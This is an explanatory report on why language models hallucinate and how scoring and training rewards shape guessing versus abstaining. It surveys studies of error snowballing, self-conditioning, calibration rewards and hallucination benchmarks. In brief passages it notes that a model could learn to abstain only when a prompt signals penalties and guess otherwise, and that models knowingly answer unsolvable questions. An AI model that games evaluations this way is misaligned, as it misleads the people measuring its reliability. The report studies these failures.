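Experiments on simpler tasks show more closely how one error leads to another. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions. The questions were about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

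GPT-4 answered in one conversation that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it was not.

Both models committed to "Yes" or "No" at the start of more than 95% of their answers. A model does too little computation before each token to test a large number for primality, so its first word is partly a guess. The model then has to continue from that word. After "No", the most plausible continuation is a factorisation, which will be false if the number is prime. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives a compatible account, in which repeating a wrong answer strengthens the learned association between the text and further false statements.

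The researchers extracted the false claim from each wrong explanation and asked the same model about it separately. GPT-4 recognised 87% of its false claims as incorrect, and ChatGPT recognised 67%. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain most of these errors. The false factorisation is a reasoning error in this report's terms, but the senator questions produced hallucinations in the same way. GPT-4 stated that Senator John P. Hale had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but correctly named Bowdoin when asked separately about his college.

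The models' accuracy on the original questions, 17% for GPT-4 and 40% for ChatGPT, is less informative because the correct answer never varied within a set. Every number in the prime number test was prime, so the answer was always yes, and in the other sets it was always no. A model that habitually starts with the wrong word would fail an entire set, which may be why GPT-4 did worse than the weaker ChatGPT.

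Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question removed the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers included a claim in the reasoning that the model could identify as false when shown it separately. In one case, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then planned a route using the invented one.

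### Errors already on the page

Sinha and colleagues found that past errors can lower a model's accuracy even when later steps don't depend on them. They designed a task that needs no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt lists many five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names one word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total.

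Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the first group, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Their accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. The researchers marked an update as correct if it followed from the model's own previous total, so errors carried forward from earlier turns don't explain this decline.

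The decline could have come from the length of the conversation or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the earlier turns with artificial ones containing a chosen share of wrong answers. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, while smaller models had declined. As the share of errors rose, the large models also became less accurate. Scale had largely removed the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors, which the researchers call self-conditioning.

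A likely reason is that pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text in a way that matches what came before. The most probable continuation of a record full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. A similar effect may contribute to why hallucination increases over successive turns in *HalluHard*.

Telling the models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, because the checks used up space in the input and introduced new arithmetic errors. Deleting older turns worked better. This was easy to do here because each step needs only the latest total, but a model helping a lawyer with a contract can't safely discard the first half of the document.

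Qwen3 models did not have this problem when they were set to think before answering. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the history contained no errors or only errors, and their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Developers train thinking models with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, and this may have weakened the models' tendency to continue the pattern of the earlier text. The software also removed the model's earlier reasoning from the input at each turn, which may have helped. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

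Written reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single answer. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers from the list. With it, the leading models of 2025 completed the numbers of steps shown below. The last column applies the simple formula, which assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, that steps are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error.

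| Model | Steps completed with 80% success | Implied reliability of each step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point in per-step accuracy, yet GPT-5 completed a chain 18 times as long. The task is artificial, and success at it doesn't guarantee success at messier work, but it is good evidence that thinking reduces execution errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* likewise attributes growth in the length of tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use.

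### Familiar pieces in unfamiliar combinations

A model may also do each step correctly without having learned how the steps fit together. Dziri and colleagues studied this with multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They drew each solution as a graph in which every intermediate result points to the results that use it. To multiply 7 by 49, for instance, one works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6. One then works out 7 × 4 = 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and writes 34 in front of the 3 to get 343.

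Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when the training examples included the intermediate steps. A person who has learned long multiplication can apply the same rules to longer numbers, so GPT-3 had evidently learned something other than these rules.

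Dziri and colleagues argue that GPT-3 had learned to match familiar fragments of calculations. For problems it got right, the partial calculations needed had appeared much more often in the training data than for problems it got wrong. This correlation doesn't settle the matter, because simple fragments are probably both more common and easier. One shortcut is easy to see, though. Models learned to get the last digit of a product right even when the rest of the answer was wrong, and that digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

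The graphs also let the researchers classify the errors within a solution:

- A local error is a wrong calculation from correct figures, such as 7 × 9 = 62.
- A propagation error is a correct calculation from a wrong figure, such as carrying on from 62 to reach 342.
- A restoration error is a wrong calculation that happens to give the right value, such as writing the carried digit as 5 and then stating that 28 + 5 = 34.

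Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones, so many errors came from correct calculations on wrong inputs. Restoration errors show that a model can also reach a right answer through wrong steps. When models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from the fine-tuning data, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one error in the steps leading to them. Checking only the final answers would have missed these errors. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised many of the answers.

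Later results weaken the conclusion in *Faith and Fate* that such limits may be inherent. Sinha and colleagues repeated their test with chains of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel than sums. Without written reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices, but with it they could handle substantially longer chains. Reasoning models therefore make fewer errors in combining steps, at least where the rules are clear and every step is easy to write down. Working on the problem before answering should also make them less likely to start with a hasty answer and then justify it. However, a false statement early in the reasoning can still lead to errors in everything that follows.

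### When a familiar association wins

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test for errors in which the model has all the facts it needs but follows a more familiar line of thought. In one example, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there.

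Their benchmark, TrapQA, has two parts. One contains 500 everyday choices like this, in which the tempting option breaks a condition stated or implied in the question. Gemini got 3.6% of them wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Most of these mistakes are reasoning errors in this report's terms.

The other part describes a scientist in words that fit two similar people, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. When the models were given only the candidates' names, 2.5% to 37.2% of their answers were wrong, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of these errors, as with Senator Hale's college, the model could correctly state the relevant facts when asked about them separately but didn't use them to answer the original question.

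Hu and colleagues explain the errors by frequency in the training data. In their theory, a question activates two associations, such as "short distance, so walk" and "car wash, so take the car". Roughly,

odds of the wrong answer ≈ (frequency of the shortcut ÷ frequency of the right association) × (confidence in the shortcut's answer ÷ confidence in the right one)

To derive this, they assume that the wording of the question doesn't change the relative strength of the two associations, which comes close to assuming the failure the theory is supposed to explain. They acknowledge that the formula no longer applies when a model has often seen the two cues together and learned which one matters. Their questions were also designed to cause these mistakes, so the percentages don't estimate how often models make them in ordinary use.

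Still, the result extends the earlier findings about rare facts. A corpus can state both facts many times but contain few examples of people weighing them against each other, and repeating either fact more often wouldn't add such examples.

### Scarce procedures

Models seem to learn methods for solving problems differently from facts, even though methods can be as rare in a corpus. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) took a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the pretraining data of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and estimated which documents in it had most influenced the models' answers.

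Each answer to a factual question depended on a mostly different set of training documents. For simple mathematical problems, the same document often had a similar influence on many problems of the same type. The most influential documents tended to show how to reach a solution using a formula or code. A model that has seen enough worked examples of a method can apparently apply it to numbers that do not appear in its training data, but it cannot work out arbitrary facts this way.

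*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tested whether step-by-step reasoning still works on problems unlike those in training. The researchers trained models from scratch in an artificial environment, where they controlled exactly what the training data contained. They then changed the type of task, the length of the problems or the format of the question. Step-by-step reasoning worked on problems similar to those in training but became unreliable as the problems grew less similar.

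The two results are compatible. Ruis and colleagues tested simple mathematics, which has many demonstrations on the web, while the artificial experiments tested problems that lacked demonstrations in the training data. Large models train on a much wider range of problems, so fewer of the questions people ask will be new to them. The artificial experiments are therefore better evidence that a boundary exists than of where it lies for a commercial model.

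If a model lacks demonstrations, developers can create some of them with a program, which can generate any number of correct sorting or arithmetic exercises. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that particular kinds of generated data improved particular algorithmic skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on such abstract data before ordinary text, code or mathematics. It reports that this taught the models something the ordinary data did not and improved later training.

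This works for procedures that somebody can state as an algorithm, but not for a doctor's way of narrowing down a diagnosis or a lawyer's sense of which argument to drop. For undocumented skills like these, a model may have only finished reports to imitate. It could then produce a document that has the right headings but whose conclusions don't follow from the evidence, like the memo that recommends drug B.

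### Finding the first wrong step

When a long task fails, the visible mistake is often a consequence of an earlier one. In multiplication, a program can find the first error by comparing each intermediate figure with the correct one. There is no equivalent set of correct steps for an agent searching the web or repairing software, because several plans may be reasonable and an unsuccessful search may be a necessary step towards a successful one.

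Researchers therefore read the records of failed runs. Sinha and colleagues went through a collection that Zhu and others had annotated in 2025, looking for runs in which an agent repeated or built on its own earlier mistakes. Typical cases involved an agent that misjudged its progress from its own previous output, or noticed a failure but blamed the wrong cause and planned accordingly. The shares of failures that fitted this description were roughly:

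| Benchmark | What the agent does | Failures resembling self-conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions that need research and tools | 20% |
| WebShop | Finds a product in an online shop | 33% |
| ALFWorld | Carries out household tasks in a text-based world | 48% |

In one ALFWorld run, an early summary left out which objects the agent had examined and what it had found. Later summaries left out the same kinds of details, so the agent kept losing information it needed. In a WebShop run, the agent repeatedly reworded its query and paged through irrelevant results.

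These percentages depend on one team's reading of other people's annotations, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective. The resemblance also doesn't prove that the earlier mistake caused the later ones. An agent that can't do a task at all will make errors throughout the run, whether or not it is copying its earlier ones.

Zhao suggests a more direct experiment. Agents would repeatedly attempt the same task, cut off at several lengths, and researchers would insert errors at known points in some runs. Comparing those runs with untouched ones would show how often an agent notices a false result, how often it recovers, and how much further damage the error does if it isn't corrected.

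## Why models guess, and how they are trained to abstain

Models can sometimes detect that they lack the information to answer a question, as the experiments with invented names showed, yet they often answer anyway. One explanation is that most tests, and most of the rewards used in post-training, score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know".

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model assigns its best guess a 5% probability of being right, guessing has an expected score of 0.05 points, while abstaining scores zero. In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response to such a test, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The list of possible answers is finite and at least one is right, so at least one has a probability above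 zero, and giving that answer has an expected score above zero.

The paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it makes nearly four times as many errors.

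GPT-5-mini's original accuracy also understated what it knew. When the researchers told the model that only right answers would earn credit and asked for its best guess, its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. Accuracy had risen by about 6 points and errors by about 56, so roughly one in ten of the extra answers was right. GPT-5-mini had evidently been abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

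Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards. Only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gives little. It uses model judges to mark replies to real users out of ten. Under its marking guide, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and "I don't know" could well count as such a reply. A fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

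Developers use such scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods. A method that turns errors into abstentions but loses a few right answers will look worse on these scores.

### A price for wrong answers

Some human exams discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

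p − (1 − p) × L

from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
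| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With a threshold of 0.75, a model should abstain when its confidence is 60% and answer when it is 80%. The examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 0.75 points for an abstention and nothing for an error.

This works only if the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. If a model is 90% sure of answers that are right half the time, it will keep answering and lose an average of one point per question when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. Santosh Vempala, in a talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, used the term "behavioral calibration" for abstaining exactly when confidence falls below the target.

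No single confidence threshold suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't assign them scores. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. Neither the ranking nor the net score shows what rewards the developer used in training.

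### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which puts the marking scheme in the question itself. A prompt might say that a wrong answer loses 3 points, or that only right answers count and the model should guess if unsure. The same model can then guess when guessing is useful and abstain when it isn't, much as students do when they know how an exam will be marked.

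They tested whether this would change which methods look good. The method they chose is a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the software returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know".

They ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions through four models, first without mentioning any marking scheme. The error rates below follow from the paper's scores with and without a penalty of 1, so they may be off by a point:

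| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

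They then added the marking scheme to each question. The average scores per question became:

| Model | No penalty: without check, with check | Penalty of 1: without check, with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

Now the check helped in every case, including at penalties of 3 and 9. The gains with no penalty need a caveat, though. Abstaining is pointless there, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of two answers. The proposal does allow the method to change with the scoring rule, but a method with that freedom is unlikely to do worse under any rule, so the result is less surprising.

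The penalty and its announcement had separate effects. Deducting a point per error without telling the models was enough to make the check look better for all four. Announcing the penalty changed how the models behaved, and they generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the researchers silently deducted a point per error and 0.18 when they told it about the deduction.

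The four models without the check knew the penalty and responded to it, but they remained badly overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The main obstacle to developers adopting such tests is that a cautious model does worse on current leaderboards, which puts the first developer to switch at a disadvantage. Kalai and colleagues argue that new hallucination benchmarks won't help because the main leaderboards rarely include them. They say open-rubric versions of the main benchmarks would let a cautious model keep its accuracy by guessing when told to. The GPT-5-mini result supports them on this.

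A harder problem is that people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it needs to be. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary questions, which don't state a penalty for errors, are closer to real use. A model could learn to abstain only when a prompt mentions penalties and guess otherwise, and an open-rubric test would not catch this. It would be better for the model to judge the stakes from context, but then someone has to decide what the right judgement was.

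### What ordinary reinforcement learning does to refusals

A benchmark influences a model only through developers' choices. In reinforcement learning, the score changes the model's weights directly, because training makes rewarded outputs more probable. The standard reward for reasoning models uses the same scheme as the benchmarks, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including abstaining.

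In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect on small open models trained on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. To test refusals, they used another model, o3-mini, to make some of the problems unanswerable. In one, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, erases one, and gives the average of the rest, and the model must find the erased number. The altered problem omits the fact that the numbers start at 1, so many answers fit. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

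All the models refused unanswerable questions much less often after this training, and most of them almost never did. The researchers then repeated the training with spoiled versions in place of 10% of the problems. The reward was 1 for solving a sound problem, 1 for saying "I don't know" to a spoiled one, and 0 otherwise. The table gives results after ordinary training and after training on the mixture:

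| Model | Refuses spoiled maths problems | Refuses unanswerable factual questions | Right on AMC 2023, a maths competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 73% | 1%, 94% | 55%, 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2%, 90% | 9%, 99% | 57%, 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 75% | 1%, 70% | 15%, 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 1% | 16%, 35% | 57%, 47% |

The competition has only 40 problems, so the accuracy losses measured on it are uncertain. On the four larger sets of maths problems, changes in accuracy ranged from a 5-point loss to a 2-point gain. The smallest model lost accuracy and barely learned to refuse spoiled problems.

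The jump on factual questions is impressive because the training contained only mathematics, but the test used questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live. The answerable test questions were all mathematical, so the results don't show how often the models refused factual questions they could have answered. The reward gave the models a reason to spot broken problems, but "I don't know" still gets the same reward as a wrong answer on a sound problem, so they had no reason to abstain when a sound problem was too hard for them.

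A broader test supports the same conclusion. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out essential information. For example, if a user asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight, a good response is to ask for it.

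One study tested 20 models and used another model to judge whether each reply abstained. The judge was correct on 88% of a hand-checked sample. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their versions without that training, even on mathematics and science. Letting them reason for longer generally improved their accuracy but made their abstention worse.

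A reasoning model's training differs from its predecessor's in many ways, so comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of the reward. Tülu 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of post-training, so the stages can be compared directly. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

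The reasoning models sometimes expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models can detect internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. So when a question lacks necessary information, part of the problem is that models fail to act on a signal they already have, which supports the view that grading is to blame. When a model never learned a fact, however, it may have no comparable signal to act on.

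### Rewarding right answers, wrong answers and abstentions differently

The obvious remedy is to penalize wrong answers in the training reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the threshold rule, this should teach a model to answer only when it is more than 50% sure.

Their training method samples several answers to the same question and compares them. Each answer gets an "advantage":

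advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, and both earn −1, as under a right-or-wrong reward, neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-way reward, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. In a group with two right answers, one abstention and one wrong answer, the abstention's advantage is about −0.3, so the model learns to abstain less on that question. The three-way reward therefore encourages abstention on questions the model keeps getting wrong and discourages it on questions the model often gets right.

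Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. These are shares of all questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without documents** | | | |
| Before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| **With documents** | | | |
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
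| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

This is direct evidence for the scoring argument, because the two versions had the same starting model, questions and training method. The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention, while the three-way reward increased it and cut errors by more than half.

The caution reduced the number of right answers. Across four question sets without documents, the three-way version of Llama gave about a sixth fewer than the right-or-wrong version, and the three-way version of Qwen2.5-7B gave about a third fewer.

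The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. An abstention worth a makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of (1 + a)/2, which gives the thresholds below. The last two columns score the results in percentage points, first with a penalty of 1 and then with a penalty of 3:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
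|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward strikes the best balance. But they score models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the neutral reward itself, so one would expect it to win. If each wrong answer subtracts 3 points instead of 1, the more cautious model comes out ahead, so a developer has to choose the reward to suit the use.

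An older procedure, R-Tuning, uses labeled examples to train a model to abstain. In the version that Wei and colleagues tested, the model answers each training question 256 times. If every answer is wrong, the developers replace the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know", then fine-tune the model on the revised data. The labels reflect which questions the model could answer before fine-tuning, so they go out of date as it learns. R-Tuning can also make a model abstain on questions it could already answer. Before any fine-tuning, Llama got 83.0% right on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems not used in the training. After R-Tuning, it abstained on 91.3% of them. When trained with the three-way reward instead, it abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

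### Rewarding honest confidence

A three-way reward builds one threshold into the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1, so that a user or a program can set the threshold afterwards. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. A confident right answer scores 1, a confident wrong answer scores −1, and a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.2 scores −0.04.

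One might worry that a model could collect an easy reward by giving an answer it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of zero. It can't. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is highest at q = p, so the best strategy is to state confidence honestly. Substituting q = p gives p − p(1 − p) = p², so an answer scores higher the more likely it is to be right, and a deliberate error scores zero.

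Both parts of the reward matter. With the Brier term alone, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. The logarithmic scoring rule, also common, fails even when combined with the reward for being right. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would then earn about −0.31 on average, still less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

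Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the amount of missing information would vary. The results below include calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, and AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

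| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| **Six other question sets** | | | |
| Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

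The confidence reward lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and not at all elsewhere. The improvement in calibration came mostly from training, since asking the right-or-wrong model to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34.

On unfamiliar question sets, the typical gap was still 21 points, too large for anyone to rely on the model's stated confidence. When Damani and colleagues sampled several incompatible answers to the same question, the model's confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

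The HotpotQA figures also show the difference between calibration and discrimination. The calibration error is nearly zero, but an AUROC of 0.69 means that a wrong answer gets more confidence than a right one about three times in ten. The reward taught the model to report confidence that matches its accuracy on average, but taught it much less about which of its answers are wrong.

### Hedging instead of abstaining

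Yona and colleagues think this second problem limits what better incentives can achieve. Their simulation showed that a model with mediocre discrimination can avoid most of its errors only by withholding many of its right answers. They call this loss a "utility tax" and estimate that it drops below 5% only with an AUROC of at least 0.95, which no published method reaches on questions that depend on knowledge.

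The model in the earlier example is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time. If it answers 100 questions without expressing doubt, the user gets 40 falsehoods, and if it abstains on all of them, the user loses 60 correct answers. A penalty can move the model from answering everything to abstaining on everything, but it cannot help the model identify the 40 errors.

Vempala, by contrast, said in his talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Strictly he is right, since a model can always abstain. The dispute is over how many right answers would be lost. The TruthRL results suggest that incentives account for a great deal of hallucination, because changing the reward removed most of the errors, but the loss of a sixth to a third of the right answers shows that the tradeoff is real. Yona and colleagues cite further evidence of it from work that trained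 models to confess to misconduct. The models learned to admit intentional violations of their rules, but this didn't carry over to hallucinations, presumably because a model can't confess to an error it hasn't detected.

Yona and colleagues propose letting the model answer all 100 questions and say when it is unsure. They call this "faithful uncertainty" and treat it as one part of metacognition, which they define as the ability to recognise one's own uncertainty and act on it. The model's words should match its internal state. "I am confident" should mean that the model would give the same answer if asked again, and "I think" should mean that it might well give a different one. Developers can check this by sampling more answers, without knowing which answer is correct. Yona and colleagues argue that this makes faithful uncertainty more achievable than eliminating errors.

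If a model adds "I may be wrong" to every sentence, the warning doesn't help users decide which sentences to check.

The proposal also depends on redefining hallucination as confident error. The 40 wrong answers are still wrong, and a reader in a hurry may ignore the hedges. Faithfulness also doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently. In the doctor's memo, the invented trial would probably change if the model wrote the memo again, so a faithful model would flag it. The outdated 20 mg dose would probably stay the same each time, so a faithful model would state it confidently. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can fix them. The reward used by Damani and colleagues would penalise a confident outdated dose if the grader had the new edition.

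Users may prefer decisive answers, but Yona and colleagues argue that a model can express doubt about a single date or line of code without hedging the rest. A more technical objection is that models may contain a better signal of truth than anyone has yet extracted, in which case models could abstain without withholding as many correct answers. Yona and colleagues think the signal is worth looking for but doubt that a single one could cover all rare facts.

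Training a model to hedge faithfully has the same problem as R-Tuning. A fixed set of examples labels some facts as uncertain, but the facts the model can recall change during training, so some of the labels train it to hedge on facts it has since learned. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, instead of hedging based on its own uncertainty.

In a long task the model often has to act, and a hedge is useful only if it changes the next action. An agent should look up a dose it is unsure of, and can skip the search when it is sure. Yona and colleagues report that current search agents do this badly and often search for things they already know. A later step can also drop the hedge. If the model first writes that the dose is "probably 20 mg" and later multiplies 20 by 14 to order two weeks' supply, the order form will list 280 mg without the "probably".

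## Measuring hallucination

Most of the experiments so far used short questions, where each reply is right, wrong or missing. A single grade of this kind doesn't suit a long memo, which may contain forty true statements and two false ones. Researchers have therefore built separate tests for short questions, long answers and finished pieces of work. Most of these tests report a "hallucination rate", but the term means something different in each.

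### Short questions

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, was for a time the usual test of hallucination. It is now of little use for testing models that can search the web. Fan and colleagues point out that GPT-5 with thinking and web search answered 95.1% of the questions correctly. OpenAI had estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty, so there is hardly any room left for improvement.

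In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a harder test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The test measures parametric knowledge, which still matters when a model can search, because choosing the right search terms depends on it. The paper gives the example of a question about "MCP", which stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that searches for "Multi Client Persistence" will find nothing useful.

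The test has two main scores:

index = % right − % wrong

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + unanswered)

The index deducts one point for each error, which amounts to the 50% threshold described earlier. The hallucination rate leaves right answers out of its denominator, so a rate of 11% means that a model gave a wrong answer in 11% of the cases where it failed to give the right one, not that 11% of all its answers were wrong.

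According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the index on 1 November 2026 with a score of 54, and its hallucination rate was 11%. These two numbers are enough to work out the rest. If r is the share of questions it got right and w the share it got wrong, then

r − w = 0.54 and w = 0.11 × (1 − r)

which gives r ≈ 0.59 and w ≈ 0.05. The other 37% of its replies were partial answers or abstentions. The same arithmetic works for other models:

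| Model | Index | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Score if each error cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025, original questions | 5 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | −57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026, v1.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026, v1.1 | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model but rarely abstained. It gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones per hundred questions. Someone who checks every answer anyway might still prefer it, but the last column is probably a better guide for anyone who can't check.

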